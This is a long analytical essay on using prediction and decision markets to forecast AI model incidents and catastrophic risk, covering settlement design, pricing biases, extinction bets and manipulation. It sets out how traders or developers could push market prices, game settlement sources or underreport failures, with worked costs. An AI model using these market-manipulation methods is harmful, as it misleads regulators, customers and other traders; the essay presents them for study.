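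Settling contracts only in randomly decided cases creates a new risk of manipulation. Suppose an organisation makes 1% of its decisions by coin toss and settles contracts only in those cases. In the other 99%, it follows the prices four times out of five. A firm competing for a $1 million job could bid up its own contract and get the job 79% of the time, while its trades would settle only 0.5% of the time. It could stake $158 million on a false price and still expect to break even. An honest trader betting against that price would have to lock up a similar sum for a 1 in 200 chance of payment. One suggested remedy is to sell traders tickets for about half a cent each that pay $1 only if their trades settle, and to accept those tickets as stakes.

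### Whether anyone would randomise a release

Deciding at random is surely unacceptable when the risks are catastrophic. D would sometimes have to release the more dangerous version of M because a random draw selected it, and if people died, D would have to explain this to their families. A regulator would also have to explain to companies why it had refused a safe model by lottery.

Hanson has suggested rolling two dice before a decision and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to decide, with contracts conditional on that result. A company that makes four major releases a year would toss the coin about once in nine years. Few people would research a contract that settles so rarely.

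Randomising is common for smaller decisions. Software companies often give a new feature to a random sample of users, and D could add S for a random 5% of its customers. But D would then learn the effect of S from the trial, without needing a market. A market could still help by predicting the result early, or by helping D choose which of fifty possible safeguards to test.

Later designs are meant to avoid the lottery. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose that the decision-maker keep some evidence private and ask people to forecast that evidence instead of the final outcome. D might secretly test M in a laboratory with and without S, and ask traders to predict the results. D can pay them as soon as it reveals the results, whatever it decides, so nobody has a reason to lie about an option that D won't choose.

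If D has no evidence of its own, it can recruit an adviser who has some in exchange for a share of the profits. It can instead ask two people for their evidence and pay them when their reports agree, with a penalty for those who agree blindly. In simulations with two options, AI agents that learned under the first design did about as well as a calculation using everyone's information.

The simulations assumed that each person's evidence was independent and equally reliable, and that the decision-maker reported her own evidence honestly. D's test would also have to resemble real use, because the traders would be predicting what D's testers find, and the testers may never have thought of the nurse's dosing error.

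People who know about M may also care about the decision, like a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) combines a forecasting stage with a vote in which extra influence becomes steeply more expensive. With two options, the result approaches the best possible one if no individual's stake is large compared with the total benefit. But this method also gives every option some chance of being chosen, so D still needs the lottery.

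### Proposals designed to pass

Someone who proposes a decision can also design the proposal so that the prices favour it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes five ways to do this in organisations that run on cryptocurrency tokens. It assumes that a proposal passes if traders value the token at least 2% more with it than without it. Its figures are illustrative and don't come from real attacks.

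In one example, somebody asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign that has a 20% chance of including a certain partner. The campaign would be worth $1.2 million with the partner and $100,000 without, so funding it would lose the organisation $280,000 on average. But the proposal is likely to pass only if the partner joins, so traders price it as though the partner will join. A proposer can therefore gain by leaving important details undecided until trading has begun.

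Vagueness also discourages people from betting against a proposal. Someone who thinks a proposal is probably bad might expect to make $26,000 by betting against it if she is right and lose $60,000 if the hidden details turn out to be good. With a 40% chance of good details, she expects to lose $8,400, so she doesn't bet.

Other proposers count on outspending their critics. One asks for $300,000 for work that is worth that price and would cost $180,000 to carry out. The proposer buys tokens to hold up the price, which costs only $120,000 if few people sell, and can then take the $300,000 without doing the work. Another asks for $1 million for useless consulting and spends $400,000 buying tokens for the same purpose.

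Always following the better price can be a bad policy even when the prices are accurate. Suppose a supplier asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw them and cause damage if the proposal fails. Once the supplier has made the threat, paying is better than refusing. But an organisation known to refuse every threat would receive fewer of them, and one that always follows the better price can't commit to refusing.

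A contractor selling D a monitoring system could try most of these. The defence is to have reviewers who reject vague proposals, enforce promises and refuse threats, but the reviewers could abuse that power to favour their own proposals. So D would need a trusted panel before it could safely run the market.

One reader thought the danger was mostly theoretical, because a single successful extraction would make traders expect others. He said he would mark down one organisation's token by 5% to 10% for a proposal that extracted only 1% or 2%. The reply was that each proposal faces the same test separately, so passing one doesn't make the next easier to pass.

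### Trials so far

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up a market on the two coins and promised to reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before closing. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Dynomight had correctly predicted the overbidding, but also acknowledged that the prices reflected cause and effect by the time the market closed, as Hanson's argument implies.

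The newsletter's objection was that real decisions seldom come with exact odds and a scheduled revelation. But an audit that finishes the day before a release is fairly close to a scheduled revelation.

In a second Manifold experiment, traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who fixed each move before trading opened. Each round had three contracts, one for each move, on whether the traders would win the series, and the traders played the move whose contract had the highest price. Tumbles could bet too, except in the last 12 hours. The traders won the series 4–3, but picking moves at random would also win about half the time.

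Ford ran a more practical trial as part of the corporate markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. Employees traded on whether customers would like possible new car features, on condition that Ford tested those features in its usual market research. Some of the contracts were overpriced. One explanation is optimism, and another is selection bias, since managers who choose to test an in-car vacuum cleaner may know something in its favour. Ford changed the rules partway through because settling the contracts would have revealed its research, and from then on traders were in effect betting on one another's opinions.

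The cryptocurrency organisations that use decision markets have real money at stake, but they usually judge proposals by the price of their own token. A proposal may raise that price just by looking confident, so confusing a sign of success with a cause of it does less harm there than in a market on AI incidents, which traders' confidence doesn't make less likely.

### Asking a panel directly

D can ask a panel how likely an incident would be if D released M regardless of what the audit found. D can also show the panel the audit and ask only about M. Neither question requires a lottery or refunds.

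Panellists can still answer the wrong question. Many will start from how often released models have failed, but companies chose which models to release, so in the audit example these panellists would answer 3.6% instead of 7.4%. The wording of the question also matters. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* (2024) distinguishes between asking what happens in worlds where someone does a thing and asking what happens if I do it. LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress answer the first kind of question, so they don't show how much safety a government would gain by slowing AI down.

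A facilitator can catch some of these mistakes by asking for the risk after a good audit, the risk after a bad one, and the chance of each. If a panellist says 2%, 20% and 70% but puts the overall risk at 4%, the others can see that the estimates are inconsistent. The panel can also ask why D chose to use S on some models and not on others, which a trader has to guess.

But nobody can score the panel's answer about the option D rejects. An adviser who wants M released could exaggerate the danger of every alternative without being proved wrong. D could remove the incentive to recommend a bad option by giving a single adviser a share of the profits from its decision, at least if the profits reflect the harm. Wang and Pfeiffer say that how to reward several advisers who may disagree is an open question.

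The best check is to have the panel predict the results of experiments. If D tries S on a random 5% of its customers, D can collect the panel's estimates beforehand and compare them with the result. A panel that has correctly predicted the effects of twenty minor safeguards deserves some trust on the twenty-first, even if that one is too important to test by random assignment.

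## Pricing rare and catastrophic events

D can test a panel by having it predict the effects of twenty minor safeguards, but can't cause disasters to test its forecasts of them. Markets have the same limitation and some problems of their own. How serious these problems are depends on how often the event happens and whether traders could collect their winnings afterwards.

| Event | How contracts settle | Main difficulties |
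|---|---|---|
| Frequent small failures, such as a wrong dose | Within weeks, often as Yes | Traders may overpay for unlikely outcomes, but D can measure by how much |
| Rare large accidents, such as a $1 billion outage | Almost always as No | Locked-up money distorts the price, and there are too few accidents to check it |
| Catastrophes that leave no one to pay | Only ever as No | The price hardly depends on what traders believe |

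### Overpriced long shots

In many betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes lose more money than bets on likely ones, a pattern economists call long-shot bias. If this bias affects the contract on model M, a price of 5 cents overstates the chance of a report.

In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. People who paid 10 cents or less for a contract lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. At that rate of loss, a 5-cent contract would pay out only about 2% of the time. The bias appeared at every level of trading volume, so more trading wouldn't necessarily remove it, although it seemed to weaken in 2025. All the prices came from the last ten days before a market closed, so contracts with months to run could behave differently.

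The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million trades up to March 2026 to calculate the return on purchases below 10 cents in several ways.

| Weighting | Average return below 10 cents | Payout rate of a 5-cent contract with that return |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | 4.0% |
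| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | 4.7% |
| Every group of related contracts counts equally | +4.1% | 5.2% |

The dollar-weighted figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The sign changes in the last row because long shots did worst in groups with many related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. In the technology category, which probably includes most AI contracts, long shots lost about 21% with every contract weighted equally.

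So D can't apply a standard correction. For small failures, it could work out its own by listing a few hundred short-term contracts and checking how often those priced at 5 cents paid out, but it couldn't do this for large accidents.

Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle as No. This bias may be useful in one way, because market makers profit from it, which helps cover their losses to better-informed traders.

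### Money locked up until settlement

Correcting an overpriced long shot ties up a lot of money for a small gain. If M's contract trades at 5 cents and the true chance is 3%, someone who buys No at 95 cents expects to make 2 cents, or about 2.1%. That is an excellent return if the contract settles in a week, but if it takes a year, a safe bond paying 4% earns more.

The problem grows with the length of the contract. At 4% a year, a guaranteed $1 in four years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04⁴ today, or about 85 cents. Traders who can earn 4% elsewhere will therefore pay no more than that for No on a four-year contract about an impossible event. A Yes and a No together cost $1, so they have no reason to push the price of Yes below about 15 cents.

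More generally, let *p* be the chance of the event and *v* the value today of a guaranteed $1 paid at settlement. Buying Yes is worthwhile only if it costs less than *p* × *v*, and buying No only if Yes costs more than 1 − (1 − *p*) × *v*. Between those limits, a trader who knows the true chance has no reason to correct the price.

| True chance | Uncorrected range, one year | Uncorrected range, four years |
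|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 to 3.9 cents | 0.1 to 14.6 cents |
| 1% | 1.0 to 4.8 cents | 0.9 to 15.4 cents |
| 5% | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 4.3 to 18.8 cents |

A four-year contract priced at 10 cents is consistent with every row, even though the chance in the last row is fifty times the chance in the first.

In 2025, Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. "No" shares traded at around 96 cents for months (Gebele and Matthes, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, 2026). People staked about $3.3 million over the year, and betting against the event paid 5.5% a year (Bloomberg, *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket*, 2026).

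It is less obvious why anyone bought Yes. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* suggests that some buyers were betting on other traders' need for cash. Someone could buy Yes at 3 cents and sell it at 5 if holders of No later wanted to free their money for a more promising bet. Commenters also suggested that people bought as a joke, out of sincere belief, or to earn the rewards that Polymarket pays to traders who post offers. Purchases made for any of these reasons would give no information about how likely the event is.

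Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from contracts whose outcome was almost certain and found that it averaged 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Correcting for it removed 48% to 88% of the tendency for such contracts to look more underpriced the longer they had to run. But the correction improved Brier scores by less than 1%, even for contracts more than 180 days from settlement, because most of the error in long-range prices came from ordinary uncertainty.

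An exchange can reduce the distortion by paying interest on stakes. In December 2026, Kalshi was paying 3.5% on cash and open positions to eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250. Interactive Brokers was advertising 3.14% on ForecastEx contracts in May. Polymarket promised 4% in *What are we doing?*, but only on a list of political contracts, and in March the list included nothing about AI.

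With interest at 3.5% on the exchange and 4% elsewhere, the four-year contract on an impossible event could still trade at about 2 cents. That is far better than 15 cents, but it's twenty times the right price for a one-in-a-thousand accident. The Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied also traded only in whole cents, so even the lowest price, 1 cent, was ten times the right price for such an event.

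Interest may also attract more traders. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated markets with AI traders and compared contracts lasting four days with those lasting two years. The longer wait biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 in an earlier study of a real exchange. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%. The AI traders may have been more rational than people, so the size of the effect on a real exchange remains uncertain.

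### Checking a small probability

Suppose a forecaster says that 1% of M's large customers will have a serious accident next year, but the true rate is 2%. D wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting the forecast if it's right, and an 80% chance of detecting the error if it's wrong. The standard approximation for the number of independent questions is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)]²

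which comes to roughly 800. On average, 800 customers would have 8 accidents at the lower rate and 16 at the higher one, and luck can easily hide much of that difference. Telling 0.2% from 0.1% takes about 8,000 questions. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) treats the number of rare events, rather than the number of forecasts, as the real sample size.

Small samples also tend to favour forecasters who ignore the risk. If each of twenty questions has a 2% chance of ending in an accident, there is a 67% chance that none will. If none does, someone who always says 0% gets a better Brier score than someone who correctly says 2%. Banks have a similar problem when they compare models of large losses. In simulations with up to two years of data, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) found that tests had little power to detect models that understated extreme risks, and sometimes ranked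 the worse model higher.

Before it pays for forecasts, D should therefore check whether it will ever have enough data to judge them. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends this kind of check and illustrates it with a true rate of 0.1% and between 2,000 and 20,000 forecast cells. D has few customers by comparison, and their accidents aren't independent, since one bad update could affect them all.

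These limits apply equally to panels and markets. Panels have a further problem, which is that people handle tiny probabilities inconsistently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their probability when asked to think about them.

Because accidents are rare, forecasters can instead estimate the chance of each step that leads to one. Suppose an accident requires an agent to exceed its permissions, a filter to miss this, and a monitor to miss it too, each with a 10% chance. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of an accident. Each step can be tested separately, and telling a 20% chance from a 10% chance takes only about 70 questions. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If every fault that defeats the filter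 also defeats the monitor, the chance of an accident is 1%.

Even a correct probability leaves out how much damage to expect. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Probability Conflation* that yes-or-no forecasts give little information about extreme losses, because a small error in the probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the loss.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that M causes at least $100 million in damage. In a common model of extreme losses, the chance that damage exceeds a given amount falls as a power of that amount. If ten times the damage is a hundred times less likely, losses of at least $100 million average $200 million. If ten times the damage is only about thirteen times less likely, they average $1.1 billion. A contract that pays $1 if damage reaches $100 million should trade at 1 cent in both cases.

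D could add a contract on losses above $1 billion. Its correct price would be 0.01 cents in the milder case and 0.08 cents in the worse one. Interest and minimum prices would have a much larger effect on the price than this difference.

### Contracts on extinction

Suppose one trader puts the chance of human extinction by 2030 at 0.1% and another puts it at 30%. A No share pays $1 if humanity survives. If humanity goes extinct, neither trader will be alive to bear a loss or collect a payout. The two should therefore value No shares almost equally, and neither has a financial reason to hold Yes shares until settlement. The price depends mainly on interest rates and on what people enjoy betting on.

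A reader of the essay *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* described seeing traders bet against extinction for "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". The reader added that contracts on smaller disasters have a related problem. A contract on the death of a tenth of humanity might pay out after a pandemic, but not after an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, so its price would leave out the worst outcomes.

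An expert panel can at least estimate the probability of a catastrophe that no one would survive, but any scoring that depends on the outcome has the same flaw as a market. The forecasts will be scored only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and then any forecast above zero will have been too high, so a panellist who wants a good score should say zero.

### Bets repaid in advance

Someone who bets that the world will end can be paid upfront and repay a larger sum if it survives. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

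The bet is a $100 loan that the borrower repays with $200 after 13 years only if humanity survives, so the implied probability of extinction depends on the interest rate. If safe investments earn 2% a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in that time. The bet then breaks even for both sides at a 35% chance of extinction, because a 65% chance of $200 is worth about $130. At 5% above inflation, $100 grows to $189 and the break-even chance drops to about 6%.

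The lender also has to trust the borrower to pay in 2030. An exchange would normally require a deposit, but that would defeat the point of the bet, because the pessimist couldn't spend the money before the catastrophe. Such bets therefore work best for small sums between people who know each other. They show that two people disagree but are unlikely to produce a market price.

### Precursor events

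Exchanges can settle contracts on smaller events that might come before a catastrophe. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests tying funding for protective work to such events. A donor might promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes over $1 billion in damage, or release the money earlier, when a trusted forecast of the attack's probability reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. Donors who think the attack will never happen can still make the promise, because they expect it to cost them little.

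The forecast that releases the money has to come from a suitable source. A four-year contract that pays no interest could trade at 5 cents even if everyone thought the attack was impossible.

The precursor's price is also not enough to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a $1 billion attack is 10%, and the chance of catastrophe is 2% after such an attack and 0.3% without one. The total risk is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.47%, and more than half of it comes from cases where no such attack happens first. A market can estimate the 10%, but a panel would have to supply the other two figures.

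Those figures may also change after the attack. Some LEAP panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules. If they are right, the contract's price could rise before the risk of catastrophe falls. The essay warns that the real threat may be one that nobody has listed.

### Interest rates and share prices

If people expected the world to end soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them more. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates should therefore reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. A simple version of the theory is

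interest rate after inflation = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *g* × growth in consumption

where *g* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point. Investors don't have to collect anything after a catastrophe, because the signal comes from how they save and borrow beforehand.

An expected AI boom would also raise interest rates. If *g* is 1 and people expect AI to raise growth from 2% to 4% a year, rates rise by two points, as they would with a 2% yearly risk of extinction. High rates could therefore reflect either expectation, though low rates are some evidence that investors expect neither. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates, and people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which would lower rates.

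Small risks would be undetectable in interest rates. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that risk would add about 0.04 percentage points to rates.

Share prices concern a particular company, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose D is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but shareholders expect to lose only $1 billion, because D would go bankrupt before paying the rest. That would lower the share price by 0.1%, less than it might move on an ordinary afternoon. D's profits from releasing M quickly could easily hide such a small drop.

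### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

An insurer that covers AI accidents loses money if it charges too little, as a market trader does on a bad bet. It can also demand a developer's incident logs before quoting a price and, like an expert panel, review them in confidence.

Catastrophe bonds work similarly. Investors put, say, $100 million into a fund that holds safe assets. They earn interest plus a premium from the party that wants protection, and lose some or all of the $100 million if a defined disaster happens. Because the money earns interest, the bond avoids the distortion that affects stakes that earn none.

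But a premium includes payment for taking risk, so it can't be read directly as a probability. If investors expect to lose 1% of their money a year and want another 5% for taking the risk, the premium is 6%, and anyone who reads it as the chance of a disaster overestimates that chance sixfold. A commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* makes the same point about event contracts. Two people can agree that the chance is 3% and still trade at 3.5 cents if one of them needs protection.

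D may learn more from comparing premiums than from a single premium. If an insurer quotes 6% without safeguard S and 4% with it, D can use the difference to see how much a firm with money at stake thinks S is worth. But the firm might be rewarding customers who look careful, so D would want to know its reasons.

Hurricane insurers can test their models against a long record of storms, but AI insurers have no comparable record. One fault in M could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers can limit this risk by capping what they pay or refusing cover. The price of a policy capped at $100 million gives almost no information about a $10 billion accident, and no policy would pay after extinction.

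### Forecasts scored against other forecasts

Organisers can also score forecasters against one another instead of waiting for the outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict each other's judgements, for questions about extinction. An organiser might split forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to think carefully and answer honestly, a forecaster's own careful answer may be the best prediction of that median.

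This fails if people know different things. Suppose D's engineer knows that the monitor is off and puts the risk of an accident at 20%, while everyone else says 5%. He earns the most by saying 5%. Forecasters could also all settle on a familiar number because each expects the others to choose it.

Self-resolving markets, which Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen designed for questions that nobody can check, give the engineer a better incentive. Forecasters report in turn, and each can see the earlier reports. The market has some chance of ending after each report. When it ends, the organiser scores most of the earlier forecasts against the final one, because the last forecaster has seen the most information. If the engineer says 20% and later forecasters take this as evidence, the final forecast will rise and he will earn a good score.

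The design relies on forecasters starting from the same beliefs and differing only in the evidence they have seen. The engineer can then expect later forecasts to equal his own on average, since any evidence he doesn't have could move them either way. Brown and McCormick (2026) conclude in *Carroll Mechanisms* that these markets are truthful only under this assumption.

Scoring forecasts against the last forecaster's report looks doubtful for extinction risk, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament continued to disagree. An expert who believes the risk is 3% but expects the last forecaster to be a superforecaster who says 0.4% does best by reporting about 0.4%. If the organiser were likely to put an expert last, a superforecaster would have the same reason to report 3%.

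## Manipulation of prices, settlements and events

Unlike forecasters who copy the previous forecast to earn a good score, some traders would willingly lose money to move the price of model M's contract where they want it. D might want a low price just before a launch, and a competitor might want a high one. Other traders might interfere with the report that settles the contract, or cause an incident themselves.

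### Why a manipulator might make prices more accurate

The journalist Matthew Yglesias objected that polluters might be willing to lose money in a prediction market on climate change if this undercut support for clean energy laws. In his reply, *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson welcomed such manipulators. Their trades contain no information about the event, so better-informed traders expect to profit from them, as they do from the amateurs in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Traders who expect manipulators therefore have more reason to do research.

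Hanson argues that the possibility of someone wanting to move a price makes prices more accurate on average, though not in every case. If D buys No contracts today and nobody responds, the price of Yes still falls.

In *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, Hanson and Oprea (2009) model a manipulator who wants to profit but also wants the price to be close to a target that other traders don't know. If the other traders expect a low target, they allow for it, so the average target has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate, because it raises the profits of informed traders. The model assumes that nobody runs out of money and that everyone knows how strongly the manipulator cares about the price.

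A manipulator has to be willing to lose a lot of money before research pays, though. Suppose D keeps offering Yes contracts on M at 2 cents, whatever anyone finds. A tester has a one-in-four chance of discovering that they are worth 5 cents, in which case she expects to make 3 cents on each. To cover a $5,000 investigation, she would have to be able to buy about 667,000 contracts, and D would have to put up about $653,000 to sell her that many. If D stopped after 10,000 contracts, her expected profit would cover only $75 of research.

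Hanson counts two laboratory experiments as confirmation of the theory. In one, from 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran markets in an asset that could pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one of the two amounts it would not pay and told the rest the second, so the traders' combined information identified the payout. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price. These traders bid higher, but the others allowed for this, and prices stayed as accurate as they were without the bonus.

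In the other experiment, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*) added outsiders who had to estimate an asset's value from its price alone. Some traders had a stake in the outsiders' estimates and tried to manipulate the prices.

Both experiments guaranteed that well-informed traders were present, which nobody can guarantee for M. Manipulation can also do damage without moving the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers relied too little on prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion of manipulation also led managers to choose worse policies, even when there was none. If M's contract jumped to 20 cents because of what the nurse knew, D's managers could dismiss the jump as a competitor's manipulation.

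### Attacks on election markets

Political betting has the longest record of attempted manipulation. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) examines two sudden falls in George W. Bush's price on the exchange TradeSports during the 2004 presidential campaign. On 15 October, one trader's sales lowered the price from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within five minutes of the attack's start, the overall change was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The other attack, in September, lowered the price by 13 points over 14 minutes, and its effect lasted about 45 minutes more.

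The October trader would have lost over 10% of the money by buying the shares back immediately. But if the aim was publicity, the attack was cheap, because it cost only about $20,000 and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it, while a full-page advertisement there would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944, when party operatives bet openly and newspapers often printed accusations that they were trying to make their candidates look stronger. In 1916, people wagered $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. After suspected manipulation, the odds returned close to their earlier level within days.

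Finally, they made random bets of their own on the 2000 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that academics run for research. The exchange had two linked markets on the election, so when they attacked only one, they could use the other to estimate what might have happened without the attack. Prices typically recovered within a few hours.

### A field experiment on 817 markets

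*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which found that the effects of manipulation can last. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets on the play-money site Manifold, many of them about AI, to three groups. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed a single bet in each market in two of the groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in one group and lowering it by 5 points in the other. They left the third group alone. No bet used more than $2 worth of play money.

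The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the group whose prices they raised and the group whose prices they lowered. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Some markets recovered faster than others, as these gaps after one week show.

| Markets | Gap after a week |
|---|---|
| More traders than the median market | 6.7 points |
| Fewer traders | 8.3 points |
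| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points |
| Question not on Metaculus | 7.7 points |

These differences could be due to chance, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. But Rasooly and Rozzi had predicted the pattern. A larger group of traders has more money to reverse a manipulator's price change, and traders who can look up an outside forecast have less need to treat the price as evidence.

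Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved 110 prices by 4 points each, half up and half down, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the raised group stayed higher on each of the six days for which they had full data, although the gap shrank considerably. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. Busier markets recovered at similar rates in the two experiments.

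How far the manipulators moved the price may explain much of the difference from the older studies. Anyone who follows the campaign knows roughly where the price should be, so a 44-point fall with no news looks suspicious, while a 5-point move looks like an ordinary change of opinion. More people also watched the election markets, and outsiders could compare the odds with polls or party records. The average market in the main Manifold experiment had only 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet.

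The studies also differ in what they could detect. Rhode and Strumpf's field experiment consisted of only 15 bets on two linked markets, so after a few days ordinary campaign news would have hidden an effect of a few points. In a study of hundreds of markets, the news averages out. The older results therefore show that huge attacks fail quickly, but they don't show that small ones do.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model shows why a small manipulation of the price might last. In one simulation, 11 cautious traders with different opinions undid only about 40% of it, because none wanted to bet enough to undo the rest. When traders adopted the price as their own opinion, they undid none of it. The administrator learned from the nurse's trade by the same reasoning, but if traders raise their estimates whenever somebody else buys, a manipulator can raise those estimates by buying.

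Rasooly and Rozzi think they may have understated the danger, because a real manipulator could place repeated bets of varying size.

### The cost of pushing M's price

Suppose the right price for M's contract is 5 cents, and Hanson's automated market maker runs the market with *b* at $10,000. To push the price down to 2 cents, D has to buy 9,474 No contracts for about $9,160. If D reports no incident, it gets back $9,474 and gains $311. If it does report one, it loses the $9,160. At a true chance of 5%, the push has an expected cost of

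9,163 − 0.95 × 9,474 = $163

D would gladly pay $163 if a low price reassured a hospital about to sign a contract, or a regulator deciding whether to demand safeguard S. A sponsor would have to set *b* at about $61 million to raise D's expected cost to $1 million.

A product manager at D might hesitate to lock up $9,160 of her own money until the end of the year. A competitor who wanted to frighten D's customers would need only $541 to push the price up from 5 cents to 10, because Yes contracts are cheap, and the expected cost is about $167. The competitor could then tell journalists that traders had doubled their estimate of the risk.

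Opponents can make manipulation more expensive by correcting the price. If someone restored it to 5 cents every week and D pushed it back down each time, a year of this would cost D an expected $8,500 and tie up about $476,000. Each correction requires only $311 and has an expected profit of $163, so Hanson's theory predicts that someone will make the corrections.

But that person has to know that 5 cents is right. If D is the only one with the logs, other traders may take its purchases as a sign that M is safe. If the nurse pushes the price back up, they may mistake her for the competitor. A reader of *Rah Price Manipulators* asked how an insider could prove that she wasn't a manipulator. The answer was that nobody can tell after a particular trade, and that the theory implies only that prices will be better on average. D has to decide about one model, so better prices on average may not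 help it much.

D's customers and regulators can partly protect themselves by using an average price over several weeks, which forces a manipulator to keep paying if anyone is correcting the price. Knowing who is trading would also help. From 29 January 2027, a CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). This should help investigators trace a manipulator afterwards, but it won't help traders understand a fall in price when it happens.

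### Changing the report instead of the risk

Even when traders price the contract honestly, the price can understate the risk of failure, because the contract pays only if D reports an incident. Suppose M has a 10% chance of a serious failure and D would report 40% of such failures. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 4 cents. D can change that value in several ways.

| What D does | Chance of failure | Share reported | Right price |
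|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 4 cents |
| Reports half as many failures | 10% | 20% | 2 cents |
| Halves the risk | 5% | 40% | 2 cents |
| Halves the risk and reports nearly every failure | 5% | 90% | 4.5 cents |

In the second row, M is just as dangerous as before. In the last row, the price has gone up even though M is twice as safe and D is more honest. Anyone who judged developers by these prices would penalise the best one.

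This affects conditional contracts too. Suppose safeguard S is a monitor that halves the risk and catches most of the failures that remain. The "with S" contract would trade at 4.5 cents and the "without S" contract at 4, which makes S look harmful. Choosing at random whether to use S would not correct this, because the contracts would still pay out on reported failures.

Bets on the contract make hiding failures more attractive. If D's managers held 100,000 No contracts, halving the risk would raise the contracts' value by $2,000, and so would halving the share of failures that D reports. Asking staff to define "serious" more narrowly is probably much easier than making M safer. Laws that require companies to report incidents limit such underreporting, but mostly for the worst cases.

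An exchange could settle the contract on something D doesn't control. For example, an outside evaluator might read a random sample of M's logs every month and count the failures. D could still lobby the evaluator or leave things out of the logs, but either would be harder than keeping quiet.

### The five-minute Bitcoin contract

Traders appear to have tampered with a settlement source on a large scale in 2026. In February, Polymarket introduced a contract that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin was higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. The contract was settled using a single reading of Bitcoin's price across several large exchanges. If the result was close, a holder could push the price above its starting level by buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds.

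*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that once the contract existed, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement. The price then partly reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the buyers had no real news.

They then singled out the 10% of periods with the most unusual last-second orders. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the end normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when last-second orders in these periods went against it. Over two months, about 820 of the 243,000 wallets that traded the contract made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

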